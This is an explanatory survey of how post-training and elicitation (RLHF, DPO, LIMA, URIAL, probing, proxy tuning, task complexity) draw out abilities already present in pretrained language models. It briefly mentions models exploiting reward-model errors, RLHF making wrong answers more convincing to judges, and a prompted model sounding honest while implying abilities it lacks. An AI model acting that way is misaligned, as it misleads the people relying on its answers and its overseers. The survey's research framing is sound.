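# Eliciting latent capabilities from pretrained language models as an alternative to preference-based training

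## Base models, preference training and the idea of elicitation

Eliciting latent capabilities means getting a pretrained language model to use abilities that it does not show when asked plainly. People who evaluate models for danger want to know what a system can do before its users find out. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend, hope elicitation can offer a way of training that depends less on human judgement. In the usual method, people compare answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Whether elicitation can replace those comparisons depends first on what the model has learned before preference training.

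### What pretraining leaves behind

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, software picks one, appends it and repeats the step.

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in an enormous body of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes that this text usually amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Most companies keep the make-up of their corpora private. Barolo reports that pages from the web archive Common Crawl make up 85.3% of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens.

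A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining, and it continues documents. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, by another question (in an exam paper) or by a complaint that someone has already asked it. A base model assigns some probability to each of these continuations. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name in a full sentence, adds his dates in office and stops.

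The mismatch affects content as well as form. If half the population believes a misconception, a good predictor of human text will tend to assert it in about half of its answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a useful model should be aware of the misconception without asserting it that often.

### Preference training in three steps

Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used RLHF to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, and others copied their recipe.

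In the first step, contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the result is often called the SFT model.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the team fitted a reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

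P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. If two answers have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to pick either one. If one leads by 2, a judge picks it about 88% of the time. The reward model is fitted by finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Those choices are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy.

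The third step needs prompts but no new human labels. The model answers, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in this case) shifts the parameters towards higher scores. A KL penalty holds the model back. The objective is

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model from which it starts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π's probability divided by π_ref's. The number β sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why some such term is necessary. Without it the best possible model puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward, and this would be so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

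Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

### What the penalised objective can do

The objective has an exact solution. Writing π_base for the starting model,

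π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

*EXACT* (2026) derives the formula by fixing a prompt and maximising the objective over all probability distributions on answers, with a multiplier λ to keep the total probability at one. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives r − β(log(π/π_base) + 1) + λ = 0, so log(π/π_base) equals r/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials and normalising gives π ∝ π_base exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

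For example, a base model might give two possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0 and 2, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives the first answer a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1 × exp(4) ≈ 5.46. After dividing by the sum of the weights, the second answer has a probability of about 0.86, up from 0.1 in the base model.

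If the second answer starts with a probability of zero, no reward can raise it, because training multiplies the starting probability. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point in terms of the KL penalty, which becomes infinite if the trained model gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Real networks seldom assign exactly zero, so in practice the problem is answers that start out very rare. With the same reward and β, an answer that starts at one in a million ends at about one in 18,000.

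In this idealised form, preference training reweights answers the base model can already give. The same holds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the two as one objective with different sources of reward. Reweighting also doesn't require training. Korbak and colleagues note that sampling from the untouched model and discarding bad answers can approach the same kind of target. If the task is to select good answers that the base model already gives, it is reasonable to ask how much of that selection needs human comparisons.

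Real training departs from the ideal in several ways, some of which can add material the base model lacked. Ouyang and colleagues measured the KL penalty from the SFT model rather than the base model. The SFT model had already learned from thousands of human-written answers, and such demonstrations can make likely what the base model would almost never have written. The formula also has no term for the further training on pretraining text that they mixed in to repair losses on public benchmarks. It treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. PPO and its relatives only approximate the optimum, using the answers the model samples, and there may be no parameter setting with which the network can produce that optimum. Finally, the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language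 model trained against it can learn to exploit its errors.

The formula therefore cannot show whether a given post-trained model has learned anything new. But it does give a reason to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that post-training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

### Latent capability, and what one must add to reveal it

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after a change that supplies little new information about the task. Elicitation is any procedure that makes such an ability visible in the model's outputs or readable from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. The change may be a better prompt, a few worked examples, a larger number of samples to choose from, a brief fine-tune, or a readout, which is a small classifier on the activations.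 The less information about the task the change could supply, the stronger the case that the model already had the ability.

Researchers disagree about how much training still counts as elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This definition is probably too strict, since some fine-tunes are so small that they could hardly contain the skill they reveal. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to some tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek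 R1 restored substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. Since the data was the same, the difference came from the models themselves. The larger model may already have had more of the skill, but it may also simply learn more from 29 examples than a small one does.

Before training, a model with a latent ability and a model without it can both fail the same test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes to tell them apart by counting bits. The model trains on its examples one at a time, and before each update the method records how many bits the model would need to encode the correct label, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that label. The excess description length is the sum of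 these bits minus the number the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples. It measures how much generalisable information the model absorbed from the data.

Suppose that encoding each label takes 3 bits before training and 0.5 bits after it. If the number of bits per label falls to its final level after five examples, the total excess is 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 bits. If it falls evenly over 10,000 examples, the excess is about 12,500 bits. The first case looks like elicitation and the second like teaching, although comparing the model before and after training would show the same improvement in both.

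A few bits of information can improve a model's performance a lot by showing it which kind of response a task calls for. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A model that can already produce all three needs one example to learn which kind is wanted. They also warn that a fast early gain may come from learning the answer format alone, and recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

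*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. The measure separates the clear cases, but the difference between eliciting and teaching is one of degree, since a task may fall anywhere between twelve bits and twelve thousand, and the count also varies with the training algorithm. Success rates also form a continuum. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) grades a capability by the probability that the model solves a task within a compute budget, from effectively zero to reliable success, with some tasks in between that the model solves occasionally. Someone who can draw ten thousand samples and recognise the right one will find abilities that a user with a single attempt will not.

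Failing to elicit an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note that people have sometimes elicited new capabilities from models long after their release.

### Capability and disposition

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a model can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. An older word for propensity is disposition. InstructGPT shows how large the difference can be. Contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They did so because training had changed how the smaller model tended to use its abilities, not because it had greater abilities.

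Capabilities and tendencies also differ in how they affect measured performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats more capability as always better for success, whereas too much or too little of a tendency, such as an investor's aversion to risk, can spoil a task. It adds that evaluations often conflate the two. A low score on a hard question may reflect either a refusal or an inability to answer.

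The distinction matters in practice for elicitation. A method that elicits a correct verdict on a mathematical proof shows that the model can tell good proofs from bad ones. It doesn't show whether the model will report a flaw in ordinary use, or how the model should behave when it could behave in several ways. People have to choose how it should behave, and preference data contains information about this choice that is missing from a list of the model's abilities.

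### Why look for an alternative

RLHF assumes that people can tell which of two answers is better, an assumption that becomes less reliable as tasks exceed human ability. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the judges' preferences, so if they prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one, the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Wen, Ankner and colleagues worry in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that developers who apply today's methods to superhuman models might train them to tell people what they want to hear, and there is already experimental evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to human judges. A base model that has learned enough mathematics or medicine may be able to tell right answers from wrong ones where its supervisors cannot. If so, its own ability would be a better source of labels than theirs, provided that developers can elicit it.

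Researchers try to elicit a pretrained model's latent capabilities with four families of methods. Prompting puts instructions or worked examples in front of the input without changing the model's parameters. Sampling draws many answers and selects among them, or draws from a sharpened version of the model's distribution. Probing trains a small classifier on the model's activations instead of using its output. The fourth family fine-tunes the model on labels it generated itself. Wen and colleagues used a method of this kind to train a chat assistant without human preference labels.

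## What post-training changes in a pretrained model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named and first tested the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

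### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the prompt-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

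Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. LIMA won or tied 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. It also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Using GPT-4 as the judge instead of crowd workers gave largely similar results.

Two smaller experiments bear more directly on the hypothesis. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times more Stack Exchange examples did not make its responses more helpful, as graded by ChatGPT. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training set, too few to plausibly teach a model to converse from nothing, raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

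The test prompts were mostly open-ended requests, where style counts for a lot. The study included no maths or coding benchmarks, so it could not show whether 1,000 examples bring out everything a model can do in those areas. The RLHF-trained models used for comparison also had different base models, so the effect of preference training cannot be separated from that of pretraining. The method still relied on human judgement, since people selected or wrote the answers, and Zhou and colleagues concede that this is hard to scale up. The training set contained only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

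### Gains that continue with more data

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) supplied the missing benchmarks. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24%. At least on maths, a judge's preference for chatty answers can completely hide which model solves more problems.

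They also trained models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of different sizes, up to 10,000 examples, covering maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). With b = 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The power law must eventually fail because a score cannot pass 100%, but the curves did not show the plateau that the hypothesis would predict after the first few hundred examples.

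GPT-4o then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and changed little afterwards, while reasoning errors kept falling. This is the best evidence in the paper that the later gains go beyond style. The reported correlations are weaker evidence, because total mistakes across the maths models correlated almost as closely with formatting errors (r² = 0.93) as with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98).

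In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. The base model then correctly answered 37% of questions that required combining an event with another fact, while a copy that had first been trained in multi-step reasoning on older material answered 55%. Post-training can thus add facts to a model and also make it better at using facts it learns later.

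These results don't prove that the extra maths examples taught new mathematics. A model that solves a type of problem one time in five may need thousands of examples to do so reliably, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that models may be learning to apply their reasoning more effectively. Their experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning.

### Elicitation that goes beyond style

Nathan Lambert, who post-trains open models, agrees that abilities come from pretraining but disagrees that post-training only changes style. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine but gains more speed from months of adjustments than from the new chassis. His team raised OLMoE Instruct's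 average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the model's pretraining unchanged.

Lambert's main evidence is the efficiency of reinforcement learning. Developers once tried to teach models mathematics with millions of worked examples, up to 14.3 million in one dataset. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives much better results, and he infers that it must be reinforcing behaviours already latent in the model. Counting problems overstates the contrast, because the model attempts each problem many times and gets feedback on every attempt. Researchers have tested his inference more directly by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

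Lambert himself accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and expects that teaching them may eventually become the better investment. But he writes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining. The assumption that a skill probably appeared somewhere in trillions of tokens is very hard to refute. Lambert also counts as post-training the high-quality web text that developers train a model on near the end of pretraining, and this text could easily add knowledge.

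### Counting the missing information

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose to measure the length of a computer program instead. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance δ is

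C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

which is the length in bits of the shortest program P whose average score reaches δ. A program that solved 90% of grade-school maths problems from scratch would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose the program can also read the weights θ of a language model, and that the weights don't count towards its length:

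C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

A program that performs a task using the pretrained model has to contain only what the model lacks. The information the model holds about the task is the length of the shortest program that works without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that works with it. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks are complex without the model and simple with it.

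No algorithm can compute either quantity, but any working program gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contain a compressed prompt, compressed examples with code to fine-tune the model on them, or the weights of an adapter (a small set of extra parameters). The model itself compresses the prompts and examples, so text to which it already assigns high probability adds almost nothing to the program's length.

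The experiments tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K maths problems, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which tests whether models follow automatically checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A 545-byte program raised Olmo3 32B's maths score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. A 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Most of the 545-byte and 499-byte programs is Python code for running the model, so they contain even less information about the task itself. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, fine-tuning examples at middle lengths and adapters at the longest.

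The team then compared SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B before and after post-training:

| Checkpoint and task | Program length at which performance levels off |
|---|---|
| Pretrained Olmo3 7B, GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ bits (about 0.6 megabytes) |
| Pretrained Olmo3 7B, IFEval | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (about 3 megabytes) |
| Pretrained SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (about 6 gigabytes) |
| Both models after post-training, both tasks | about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) |

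The paper's conclusion puts the last figure at less than a kilobyte. On this reading, post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pretraining made possible. But post-training also raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which the pretrained model did not reach with any program the team found.

The size of the drop calls for caution because, as the paper notes, both models saw training data for GSM8K and IFEval during post-training. The paper also counts only the first training stage as pretraining, but SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, which may account for part of the change. The gigabyte figure is also probably far too high. Six gigabytes is about enough to store every weight of a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each, so this "program" is in effect a whole new model. The maths training data takes up only about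 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should, in principle, produce the same weights.

Task complexity settles one part of the argument by putting three kinds of evidence in the same unit, program length. LIMA's supporters pointed to few examples, while others pointed to few changed parameters or to good prompts. Task complexity also shows how Raghavendra and colleagues can be right about their curves without refuting the hypothesis, since reaching a good score may take very little information and gaining the last few points a great deal. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose how short a program, or how high a score, should count as "superficial", so they report the whole curve. They also could not estimate complexity without the model, so the total information in the model remains unmeasured.

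A more serious limit for anyone hoping to do without human labels is that the measure counts the size of the finished program but not the work of finding it. For an adapter, it counts only the size of the weights, even though the team trained its maths adapters on 395,000 examples with solutions. So even when a short program shows that the model needs little information, finding that information may still take a lot of labels.

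### What a model represents and what it answers

A benchmark score also cannot show whether a model that fails lacks the relevant information or has it but doesn't use it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separated these cases by comparing models' answers with what probes could read from their activations. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions: Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B.

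One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock used 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. He measured performance as d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if the model tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. At a d′ of 1, a randomly chosen AI text gets a more AI-like score than a randomly chosen human text about 76% of the time.

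The probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it, and post-training made them worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage, the decline on the summaries occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The later stages, including preference training, changed little.

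The other task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model. Supervised fine-tuning raised the d′ of Apertus's answers from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum. For OLMo 2, d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged the statements perfectly.

To locate these changes, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another while it processed the same prompt. At layer 16 of 32, replacing the activations at the tokens of the text did not affect the authorship judgments, but replacing those at the question and answer cue that followed transferred the whole change. When the fine-tuned Apertus model received the base model's activations there, its d′ on the summaries rose from −0.04 to 0.41, almost the base model's 0.43. By that depth, the two checkpoints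 seem to have represented the text in much the same way but used that representation differently when processing the question.

That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but other results don't. In the lower layers of Apertus, part of the change was in the activations of the text itself. With negated statements in OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations at the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes negation. For at least one set of texts in four of the six model families, a probe could also read less authorship information at the answer position after post-training. Probe d′ fell by up to 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.70 in the "Think" version of OLMo 3, 0.57 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 in Qwen3. Results for Apertus were mixed, and OLMo 2 showed no decline.

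Laubrock then tried to change the judgments by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. The model's answers on the newspaper segments reached a d′ of 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training on the conversations alone. On the chats, the same training pushed d′ to −0.58. The answers on the chats followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model, and the features that mark AI news tend to mark human chats. A small training signal can bring out information that a model already has, but that information can produce wrong answers on a new kind of text.

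The models are fairly small, and the activation swaps for authorship cover only two of them. Simple word counts detect AI authorship about as well as the probes, so success at the task may be weak evidence of deeper knowledge. In many conditions a model gave the same yes-or-no answer to nearly every text, and d′ reflects only slight differences in its confidence.

### Borrowing the change from a smaller model

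If post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it has, a change learned by one model might work in another. Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning are two names for a way of trying this without training the second model. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a logit for every candidate, a score that becomes a probability after exponentiating and normalising. The method takes a small model in tuned and untuned versions and adds the difference between their logits to those of a large base model:

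logit = logit(large base) + [logit(small tuned) − logit(small base)]

The method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small base model's, then renormalises. Suppose the large base model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and tuning changed the small model's probabilities from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5. The ratios are 2.5 and 0.625, so the weights become 0.75 and about 0.44. After renormalising, the first token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

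The formula follows from the ideal solution for RLHF, in which the tuned model's probability for an answer equals the base model's probability times exp(r/β), up to normalisation. The method therefore uses the small pair's probability ratio in place of the reward and applies it to the large model. The match is exact for whole answers but only approximate token by token, because the software normalises at every step. All the models need the same vocabulary.

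Success would mean that the useful part of the change doesn't depend on the large model's knowledge. A remaining gap is harder to interpret, because tuning the large model directly may have taught it something new, or the small model may be a poor guide where the large one has more knowledge.

A related method called nudging gives some idea of how much post-training changes. *RL capability gains might mostly come from better self-elicitation*, a forum post, says that the method lets a base model write the answer and replaces only the tokens about which it is least certain with tokens from a tuned model. On GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 46.2 when guided by the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The small chat model alone scored 25.5, and the 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 48.5. The replaced tokens tended to be transitional phrases, much as Lin and colleagues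 found when they compared base and tuned models token by token.

The mathematical ability behind the extra 20 points must have come from the large base model, because the small model could not have supplied it. It is less clear how much the nudging helped, because the post gives no score for the large base model alone. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, before developers put their models through heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics, so a two-point gap there is weak evidence of how much such training adds now. The method also doesn't remove human preferences from the process, since the small chat model learned its habits from them.

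## Prompting a base model with instructions and examples

Because a base model continues documents, everything in its prompt is evidence about the kind of document it is continuing.

A base model given only the question "What causes tides?" may continue with "What is a spring tide?", because the question could be the first line of a school worksheet. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures: base models repeat the question, invent further questions, add background, or answer in a way that people find unhelpful. If the prompt instead introduces a conversation between a curious person and a well-informed assistant, gives the question to the person, and ends with the assistant's name and a colon, the model writes an answer, because an answer nearly always comes next in such a transcript. It may then write the person's next question too,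 unless the software stops it. If the question follows three others, each with an answer a few words long, the model will probably explain the tides in a few words as well.

One can describe this as an average over kinds of document d:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_d P(d | prompt) · P(answer | prompt, d)

For example, a bare question might have a 90% chance of coming from a worksheet and a 10% chance of coming from a page of questions with answers. If a question followed by its answer is 50 times as likely on the second kind of page, one such pair in the prompt raises the probability of a question-and-answer page from 10% to about 85%, and two pairs raise it to 99.6%, even if the pairs teach the model nothing about tides.

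Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt contains none. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that few-shot examples often work by "locating an already learned task" rather than by teaching a new one. They found that GPT-3 could do much better with a zero-shot prompt than with examples, which suggests that the examples were not the source of the skill.

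### An assistant written into the prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to make base models act as an assistant using only a prompt. Two of the Anthropic researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The team used this text as the prompt for models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

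The team then tested whether the models favoured the better of two responses in about 200 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The prompt improved the results, and the benefit grew with model size. It helped with harmlessness, although none of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt. Adding it reduced toxicity, and when the opening text was toxic, the reduction was greatest in the larger models. The prompt made small models worse at programming problems, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Askell and colleagues suggest that larger models are more efficient at recognising what a prompt implies.

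A prompt of this length takes up most of an 8,192-token context window, the amount of text these models could process at once. Fine-tuning on the prompt would free the space but have a different effect. For example, if the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list becomes more likely to produce such lists, but it doesn't predict 64 as the first number.

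Context distillation trains a model to act as if the prompt were still there. It minimises

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The original model reads the prompt followed by the text and gives its probabilities for each next token. The model in training reads the text alone and learns to give the same probabilities. Nobody has to label anything, because the original model supplies the targets. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss.

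They did not expect prompting to solve alignment. A prompt may only get the model to imitate some mixture of the writers in its training data, and the model can then sound honest while implying that it can book a flight when it can't. To be honest about itself, a model has to describe its own abilities, which text by other writers doesn't record.

### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

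Lin and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis by looking for where tuning had changed individual answers. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing the most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the instruction and everything the chat model had written so far, then checked how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token.

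The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call the other 7.8% of positions shifted. Two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions had only supervised fine-tuning, gave similar results. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. In one example, the two models agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and on most of the details about the breed's size. The models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

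In this comparison, the base model always had the chat model's text to work from. After "Thank you for asking! The", it could fluently give the answer, but it might never have written that opening on its own. The method therefore shows that a base model can continue a good answer, which is easier than producing one. The share of shifted tokens is also a poor measure of their importance. In an answer of 250 tokens, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and a single one can determine whether the model refuses a request or gets a sum wrong.

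If tuned models differ from base models mainly in the openings and style of their answers, a prompt should be able to supply the difference. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gives three fixed questions with answers. The questions cover renewable energy, how a detective can lawfully get a confession, and how to torture a friend who stole money. All the answers include a greeting. The first two have numbered points, and the third is a refusal that suggests seeking help or going to the police.

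GPT-4 graded responses to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety on 200 harmful requests. The averages were:

| Base model | Zero-shot template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

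GPT-4 itself scored 4.80. For Llama 2 7B, ordinary examples without the special style reached only 3.18, and retrieving the most similar examples from a collection of 800,000 reached 3.72. Style made a large difference to these scores, and some of that difference may reflect bias in the GPT-based judge. People agreed with its judgements in 87.8% of paired comparisons, but people also like polished answers. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

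URIAL also depends indirectly on human preferences. Lin and colleagues collected no comparisons of their own, but they modelled its numbered lists on ChatGPT's habits, which they presume came from a reward model trained on human feedback.

### Longer conversations and stronger models

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on more base models, including GPT-4's base model. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10. MT-Bench had supplied only 8% of the instructions in the earlier study.

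| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the tuned model on the first turn only with Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-turn score rose by 0.1 points for the prompted 70-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the tuned one, so the prompt elicited little of whatever Meta had improved.

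The second-turn scores are low partly because the prompt contained only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A different set of examples raised it to 6.71, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Some of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings, the rules for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did about equally well under every setting.

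Adding more examples helped up to about 30, then stopped helping. Selecting examples carefully worked better than adding more. Searching 100 candidates for the ones that raised the score most took Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.81 with six examples, still short of the tuned model's 8.27. Because the search optimised the score on the test itself, 7.81 is probably slightly inflated, although the same prompt also did better than URIAL on a second benchmark.

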